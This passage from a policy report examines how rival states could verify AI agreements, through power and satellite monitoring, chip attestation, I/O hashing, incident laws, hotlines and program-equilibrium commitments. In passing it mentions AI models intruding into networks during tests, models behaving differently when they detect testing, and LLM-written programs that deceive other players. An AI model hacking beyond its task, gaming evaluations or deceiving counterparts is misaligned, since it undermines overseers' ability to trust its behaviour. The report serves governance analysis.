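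Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall considers clusters of only 16 H100s, each of which uses about as much power as 20 American homes. Such a cluster would stand out on a household meter. It would also stand out on a business meter of its own, because it runs around the clock and most businesses close at night. Utilities already do similar checks. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at up to about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as one of these clusters. The power company compared the power it sent out with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

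Searching electricity records won't reveal a cluster that shares a larger customer's meter, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. Parshall finds that in many scenarios they would need to make about as many visits as American workplace-safety inspectors do now, some 30,000 a year. Parshall doesn't address sites that generate their own power, or the privacy and legal objections to searching everyone's electricity records.

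Power readings are less useful for checking how much work a known data centre is doing. The energy a chip needs for each calculation varies, and the operator controls much of that variation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that a dishonest operator could hide a lot of extra work from someone who saw only the meter. Inspectors can set a much tighter limit on hidden work if they also re-run the declared work and measure the energy it needs.

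They then need records of that work and a reason to trust those records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on separate devices that record network traffic or measurements such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies.

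Attestation by the chips themselves could eventually be the most precise method. But a state has to trust that nobody tampered with the chips during manufacture, and it might have to replace many of the chips it already owns. Separate devices can work with existing chips, though nobody has built and tested many of them. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around both kinds of technology until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how loyal the people involved in cheating are.

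### What these measurements miss

All five sources are mainly about computing power, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power for the same result. The two-year run in Parshall's example would draw about 32 megawatts today. Parshall uses an estimate that algorithms would become 50% more efficient each year even under a treaty that restricted research. At that rate, the same run would need less than 10 megawatts after three years and could escape detection by satellite. If efficiency tripled every year, as the same analysis assumes for today's research, the run would fall below 10 megawatts in just over one year.

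States could also try to limit research on algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, some aimed at covert projects. But a small team can test an idea with far fewer chips than it takes to train a leading model, so inspectors would have to depend much more on what people tell them.

A model can also improve after training. Daley notes that reasoning models gain new abilities when allowed more computation for each answer, with no new training run to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that checking every use of a model is difficult. The most promising approach it identifies is to keep the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, in a few monitored and very secure places. This approach fails if someone has already copied the weights.

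Developers might also spread training across many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents. These models are small compared with leading ones, so they show that the method works but not that it can produce a dangerous model. The paper also warns that a developer could split one run between several cloud companies to stay below each one's reporting threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their maximum size. Lowering the maximum size would require inspectors to track many more owners.

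Spreading a secret project across more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find it. Suppose someone hides a single cluster among 100,000 similar businesses. Inspectors who choose at random have to visit 95,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. If the project needs 100 clusters at separate businesses, about 3,000 visits give the same chance of finding at least one. Finding one helps only if it leads inspectors to the rest or brings a penalty large enough to deter the whole project.

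### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometer readings couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so enforcing the ban would require some inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and Washington asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

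Daley uses this episode to argue that science alone can't determine how much inspection is enough. Scientists can estimate the chance of missing a test, but governments have to decide how high a chance they can accept. Opponents of a treaty can point to any remaining doubt as a reason to reject it.

He expects the problem to become self-reinforcing with AI. In his example, the United States and China agree to declare all training runs above a certain size. The software that spots an undeclared run can also combine the declared data with hiring records, satellite images and chip orders to work out how a laboratory operates. Inspected states would respond by sharing less. That would leave more doubt about cheating, so politicians in the inspecting state would demand more access, which would make the inspected side more worried about spying. Each state also has to consider what future AI might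 learn from data it hands over today. Better monitoring could therefore make agreement harder.

The earlier example, in which three sites were necessary and four were safe, shows when this happens. If AI doubles what inspectors learn at each site about both cheating and other secrets, two sites are necessary and two are safe, so the deal survives. But if each site adds 15 points to the chance of detection instead of 10, while the military value of seeing it triples from 5 to 15, two sites are still necessary and only one is safe, so the deal fails. Daley's loop is a danger when AI improves inspectors' ability to spy faster than their ability to catch cheating.

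*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an earlier article that Daley draws on, similarly argues that new technology can make agreements easier or harder. It helps if states can use it without entering the rival's territory, since they would be watching anyway, or if they can prove that a tool collects only what the agreement allows. It makes agreements harder if it helps cheats hide. AI could do all of these things, so there is no general answer to whether it helps.

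### Revealing only the answer

Daley proposes building the limit on spying into the equipment. A monitoring system should have what he calls filterability, meaning that it can separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and that the inspected side can check what the system collected, kept and passed on.

Arms control has used something like this kind of limited inspection before. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons from their warheads. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but then realised it couldn't accept them itself. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty became possible once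 both sides thought a narrower set of inspections would put few secrets at risk.

No instrument can detect a forbidden training run the way a neutron detector can detect nuclear material, but researchers are working on a substitute. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a device on every cable that carries data in or out of a cluster. The device turns the traffic into hashes, which are short codes that change if the data change but can't be used to reconstruct the data.

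Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from June 2026, describes how a full system might use these devices:

- The operator keeps its data, and the inspectors receive only the hashes.
- Later, the inspectors choose some pieces of work at random.
- The operator has to enter the matching data into an isolated computer, which checks them against the hashes and tests whether the work followed the rules.
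- The computer gives the inspectors an answer in a form that both sides agreed beforehand, and nothing else.

Random checks can be quite effective. If inspectors check 1% of all jobs, they will probably miss a single forbidden job. But if an operator runs 300 forbidden jobs, there is a 95% chance that inspectors will check at least one of them.

If the system worked as planned, it would remove most of the routine leakage that worries Daley. In the example, seeing a site would add almost nothing to the value of an attack, so a state could safely open all its sites. But the system is a draft design, and important parts of it are unsolved. It also relies on guards, cameras and physical inspections to prevent tampering, so some outsiders would still have to enter the building. And it covers only clusters that inspectors know about.

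False alarms could start Daley's loop again. Cankaya points out that a mismatch might come from a cheat, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in memory. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of jobs a day. If it checks five million, and one innocent job in a million produces a mismatch, it will raise five false alarms a day. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, with more disclosure at each step. But inspectors would then demand the most access during a serious dispute, when the inspected state would least want to give it.

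Daley warns that even if each compliance report is only a plain "yes", a series of them could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Monthly reports would hide this better than a report after each run, but they would also delay news of a breach. A warning cannot prevent a forbidden model if the developer has already trained and copied it. Daley therefore recommends checks during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious results.

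### What the law already makes visible

American states have begun to require some disclosure without an international agreement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million.

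A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028.

The shorter deadline could matter in a crisis. After an accidental intrusion like those of 2026, the victim could spend 15 days suspecting a foreign government before a report was due. A report within 72 hours would help if officials quickly told the victim.

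None of this would let China or the United States check the other's developers. The laws cover safety plans and incidents, so a developer could comply with all of them without its rivals knowing how quickly it was improving. An annual audit is also slow compared with the pace METR measured at Anthropic.

### Arms control after New START

International inspection has been getting weaker. New START was the last treaty that limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. Inspectors from each country used to visit the other's bases, but the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020 and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

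The United States and China had no such treaty. Their 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons does not provide for inspections, and a launch system's software would be very hard to inspect without exposing military secrets.

Bad relations don't rule out new agreements. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1987 missile treaty when relations were tense and the Soviet Union was violating two earlier agreements. States can also change their minds about how much secrecy they need. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders decided that their military had exaggerated the danger of inspections, and that the main risk to the military was embarrassment.

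Joint experiments can help too. American and Soviet scientists worked together to test ways of measuring nuclear explosions, and both governments revised their views of what the instruments could detect. Daley suggests that AI laboratories, chip makers and government agencies start similar tests now, before their governments fix their negotiating positions. But an international group of scientists worked for two decades to prepare the monitoring system for the later nuclear test ban. Even a tenth of that time would take AI negotiators past 2027, when the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers.

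## Can added time, communication or binding commitments make up for poor visibility?

Rivals may take years to agree on inspections, or may never agree. Meanwhile, actors who see little of each other can slow their reactions, talk to each other, or make binding commitments.

### Does waiting for more evidence help?

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed that judging several signals together can sustain restraint that instant reactions would destroy. Evdokimov and Rahman tested the idea in *Cooperative Institutions* (2014) with 248 students at the University of Minnesota. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in periods of 0.15 seconds. In each period, players earned 15 points each if both showed restraint and 2 each if both breached. If only one breached, that player earned 20 and the other got nothing. Players couldn't see each other's choices, only a signal that was bad a quarter of the time if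 both showed restraint and half the time otherwise.

A breach therefore only doubled the chance of a bad signal. If players react to each signal separately, they have to punish each other by mistake so often that they can average at most 10 points each. If each choice instead binds them for two periods, and they punish only when both signals are bad, a breach quadruples the chance of punishment, from a sixteenth to a quarter, and each player can average about 13.3 points. In the experiment's delayed version, students could still change their choices at any time but saw the signals only in batches of 100, every 15 seconds. In theory, they could have averaged more than 14.5 points by punishing only after unusually bad batches.

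Students showed restraint about 56% of the time without the delay or messages, and adding the delay reduced this by about 10 percentage points. Slowing the game to one-second periods gave them more time to react but made no significant difference.

Much of the delay's harm seems to have come from the players' opening choices. Once Evdokimov and Rahman accounted for each pair's first choices, the delay's effect on mutual restraint was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps students were less willing to start with restraint when they knew they would see nothing for 15 seconds. Governments might plan more carefully than students, but an inspectorate that publishes its findings once a year could face the same problem in its first year, before anyone has seen any evidence.

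### Removing the reward for being first

A delay can also make speed less valuable. Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that this rewards tiny advantages in speed. Suppose ten equally fast firms trade a share, and one has a standing offer to sell at $100. News then raises the share's value to $101. That firm rushes to cancel its offer while the other nine rush to buy. It wins only one time in ten, so it protects itself by offering everyone worse prices.

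Buying faster equipment doesn't end the race to trade first. Budish and colleagues studied two investments that track the S&P 500 index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved before the other, a fast trader could profit from the gap. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed.

One proposal is to collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them in an auction at a single price. A firm whose offer is outdated by news nearly always has time to cancel it, and buyers have to compete on price. Being a tenth of a millisecond faster helps only if the news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, which happens about one time in a thousand.

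AI developers could adapt this idea by agreeing to release models only on fixed dates. With four dates a year, finishing a day before a rival would lead to an earlier release only about one time in 90, so developers would have less reason to skip a final day of safety tests. But the rule wouldn't remove the reward for a lead of several months, and it wouldn't cover models that companies use only internally.

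### When can one side slow down alone?

One objection to delay is that faster rivals will exploit a slower actor. In a continuous market, a trader who waited a tenth of a second would lose every race to trade. The pauses during the Flash Crash also seem to have worked better when they applied to everyone.

A state can safely slow down alone if its missiles would survive an attack while it waits. Otherwise it needs its rival to slow down too.

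A mutual delay still requires some monitoring. Suppose two states agree to store their warheads away from their missiles, so that each would need 24 hours to prepare a launch. One secretly starts preparing, and the other notices six hours later and starts too. The first state will be ready six hours before the second, and could attack while the second has no usable missiles. The delay still makes warning easier, because each state has hours to notice workers moving warheads instead of minutes to detect a launch.

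### Keeping a person in the launch decision

Requiring a person to approve a nuclear launch also adds time, because a machine can't launch the moment it detects a threat. In November 2024, the United States and China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) sees an echo of that statement in China's account of the September 2026 Washington summit, in which China said that AI "must be kept under human control."

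The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, but then described a ban on autonomy only for "major military actions." The second version is much narrower and would let each government decide what counts as major. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

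A promise to leave launch decisions to a person can hold without verification if leaders want to make those decisions themselves anyway. It is weakest when a state expects a first strike to kill its leaders, because that state has a reason to automate its response secretly. The published wording also sets no minimum time for the decision, so an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within ten seconds would comply. A stronger rule could require a second, independent reading before anyone launches.

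Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may have better prospects than agreements on AI or nuclear weapons more generally. Nuclear diplomacy is going badly; the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, ended without an agreed outcome document.

### How unverifiable messages can improve monitoring

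*On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) shows that messages between rival firms can help them detect cheating, even when nobody can check the messages. In the paper's model, each firm sees its own sales but not its rivals' prices or sales. When firms charge the same price, their sales tend to rise and fall together. A secret price cut weakens this correlation.

Suppose two firms each have a good sales month half the time. While both keep the agreed price, they have good or bad months together 90% of the time. If one secretly cuts its price, the other's chance of a bad month rises only from 50% to 55%, and the firm that cut its price can no longer use its own sales to guess how the other did.

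Without messages, the honest firm can detect a breach only from its own bad months, which are just 1.1 times as likely after a breach. By the earlier formula for the value of restraint, that signal is far too weak to support an agreement. If both firms instead report at the same moment whether they had a good month, a mismatch between the reports can trigger a price war. When both firms are honest, their reports mismatch 10% of the time. A cheating firm does best by always reporting a bad month, but the reports still mismatch 45% of the time. A mismatch is therefore 4.5 times as likely after a breach, which raises the value of restraint from zero to about 0.71 under the developers' payoffs.

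Honest firms have no reason to lie, because a firm that had a good month expects the other to have had one too. The firms have to report at the same time, or the second could copy the first's report.

AI developers would find this harder to use. Their progress might also rise and fall together, for example when a published technique helps everyone. But a developer could run a permitted project alongside a secret one and report only the permitted project's results. A seller can't charge two prices for the same sale, so it has no second, honest-looking record to report.

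In experiments, messages have helped even when the theory gives no reason to expect it. In Evdokimov and Rahman's experiment, some students could tell their partners how often they planned to show restraint and how they would respond to the signals. These plans weren't binding, but restraint rose by about 11 percentage points. With messages and no delay, players averaged significantly more than 10 points, the most they could earn in the equilibria the theory considers. Chat helped in the Tilburg experiment too. Talking may therefore build trust or help people coordinate, as well as make threats clearer.

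### What a hotline can and can't do

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The two governments set up a direct link the following year. During the 1967 Middle East war, the United States used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were investigating an attack on an American ship, not joining the war. The message was useful partly because Soviet forces could compare it with what they saw the aircraft do.

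A simple denial is less convincing, because an attacker might deny it too. In the earlier crisis, the state that has received one alarm sees a 50% chance of attack and will strike if the chance is above 29%. Suppose an innocent rival always calls to deny an attack. If half of attackers would also call, a denial lowers the chance of attack only to 33%, and the state still strikes. The call prevents a mistaken strike only if fewer than 40% of attackers would lie.

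A hotline can also make silence look suspicious, since an innocent rival would be expected to call. But silence doesn't prove an attack, because governments sometimes ignore calls for political reasons. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. If states refuse calls to show displeasure in ordinary disputes, others will find it harder to interpret silence in a crisis.

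### A channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two countries discussed AI during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Earlier talks had been difficult. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch in Geneva in May 2024, when the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

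The summit later that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Both governments still announced the incident channel, in nearly identical words (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American version calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for it. On November 10, Bessent said the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

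A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that approval from the two leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university research centre, says China hasn't publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue. Lonergan classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce misunderstandings, because it includes no verification or enforcement.

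The accidental intrusions of 2026 show another limit, which is that a government can report only what it knows. If an American model broke into a Chinese network during a test and its developer hadn't noticed, Washington might sincerely deny any involvement. If China later found proof that the denial was false, it would have less reason to believe the next one. A fast channel between governments therefore depends on developers reporting incidents quickly to their own government. In a crisis, even New York's 72-hour reporting deadline could be too long.

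In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of American companies, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement might help them respond to a common danger, but it doesn't give Chinese developers a way to check an alarming report.

### Agents that read each other's code

Unlike a promise over a hotline, a program can bind its owner if the other side can read it. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) considers a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's code and then acts on its owner's behalf. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

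The simplest cooperative example is a program that *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls CliqueBot. For the two AI developers, CliqueBot would keep the safety limit if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise break it. If both developers submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one switches to any other program, the other's CliqueBot breaks the limit, and the developer that switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so both keep the limit even though they play only once.

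Reading each other's code makes fair cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the same game also has worse equilibria. If both submit programs that ignore the other's code and always break the limit, each gets 1 and neither gains by changing alone. Another equilibrium is unequal. Suppose A's program keeps the limit 40% of the time if B's program always keeps it with A's, and always breaks it otherwise. B's program always keeps the limit with A's program, but breaks it if A submits anything else. A then averages 4.2 and B averages 1.2. If B's program did not always keep the limit, A's would always break it and B would get at most 1, so B gains nothing by changing.

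CliqueBot is also fragile. If two developers write the same rule in different programming languages, or one adds a harmless comment, their programs don't match and both break the limit.

### Recognising cooperation in different code

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem with a program called FairBot. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will keep the limit when they play each other. If it finds one, it keeps the limit too, and otherwise it breaks it. Two FairBots don't need identical code.

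Two FairBots will both keep the limit if they search long enough for proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both FairBots keep the limit." If it were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and keep the limit, making the statement true. By Löb's theorem it is therefore provable, so both find the proof and keep the limit. FairBot also can't be exploited as long as its proofs are reliable, because it keeps the limit only with programs that do the same.

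Small changes to the rule can have surprising effects. Suppose a program keeps the limit unless it can prove that the other will break it. Two copies of this program both break the limit, even though its rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. If "both break the limit" were provable, each copy would find the proof and break the limit, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use results like this to argue that people still understand such games poorly.

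Programs can also run each other instead of searching for proofs. If both always did this, each copy would run another copy and neither program would ever finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes programs that avoid this by sometimes acting without running the other. For example, each developer's program could keep the limit automatically 10% of the time, and otherwise run the other program and copy its choice. The chain of copies eventually reaches one that keeps the limit automatically, and all the others copy it.

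A program that always broke the limit against one of these simulation-based programs would get 5 in the 10% of cases when the other acted automatically and 1 in the rest. It would average 1.4, compared with 3 for keeping the limit. Simulation-based programs work even if their code looks different, but they can't achieve every cooperative outcome that is possible when programs read each other's code directly.

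### When the code isn't what it seems

All these programs work only if each side runs the code it shows. If a developer can swap its program after the other has read it, both are back in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Checks can deter swaps without catching all of them. If a developer shows a cooperative program but runs one that breaks the limit, it gets 5 if the swap goes unnoticed. If the other developer catches the swap before it does any damage, that developer breaks the limit too, and the cheater gets 1. It would get 3 by keeping the limit, so cheating gains nothing on average if checks catch at least half of all swaps in time.

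Hardware attestation could provide such a check. But each developer would also need to know that the approved program controls everything that matters. A company could run the approved program on one cluster and train a forbidden model on another.

Language models are harder to read than the programs in these examples. A model's behaviour depends on billions of weights as well as its instructions and tools, and two very different sets of weights may produce similar behaviour. Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will stay within a safety limit in every situation. Testing a copy of the model is easier, but the copy might behave differently if it could tell it was being tested.

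*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested a more practical version, in which language models wrote programs that could read each other's code. The models also had to predict and classify other programs' behaviour. Some models wrote cooperative programs, while others wrote programs that maximised their own payoff or deceived the other player. The results suggest that readable code can support cooperation. They don't show that one developer could safely rely on another's entire AI system, which would be much harder to understand than a program written for a game.

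The same idea can apply to laws. A legislature could pass an AI limit that takes effect only when another country passes a matching law, so neither country is bound first. Both laws can start together if each depends only on the other being passed, but they could wait forever if each requires the other to be in force already. Either legislature could later repeal its law, so the other would need time to respond before a repeal took effect.

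### Commitments that make conflict worse

Binding commitments can be dangerous when each side in a dispute wants the other to give way. In the territorial dispute described earlier, a state does better to hold back if it knows its rival will challenge. Each state therefore has an incentive to set up an automated system that will always challenge, and to show it to its rival while the rival can still hold back.

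If each side commits before it sees what the other has done, both systems challenge and neither state can stop them. Poor visibility and the ability to commit quickly both make this more likely. In Cobben and colleagues' tests of language models, contracts also made it more common for both sides to refuse to give way.

A safer program would hold back whenever it could confirm that the other program would too. If neither side can verify the other's code, the program should also let a person cancel a challenge, even though this makes its threat less convincing.
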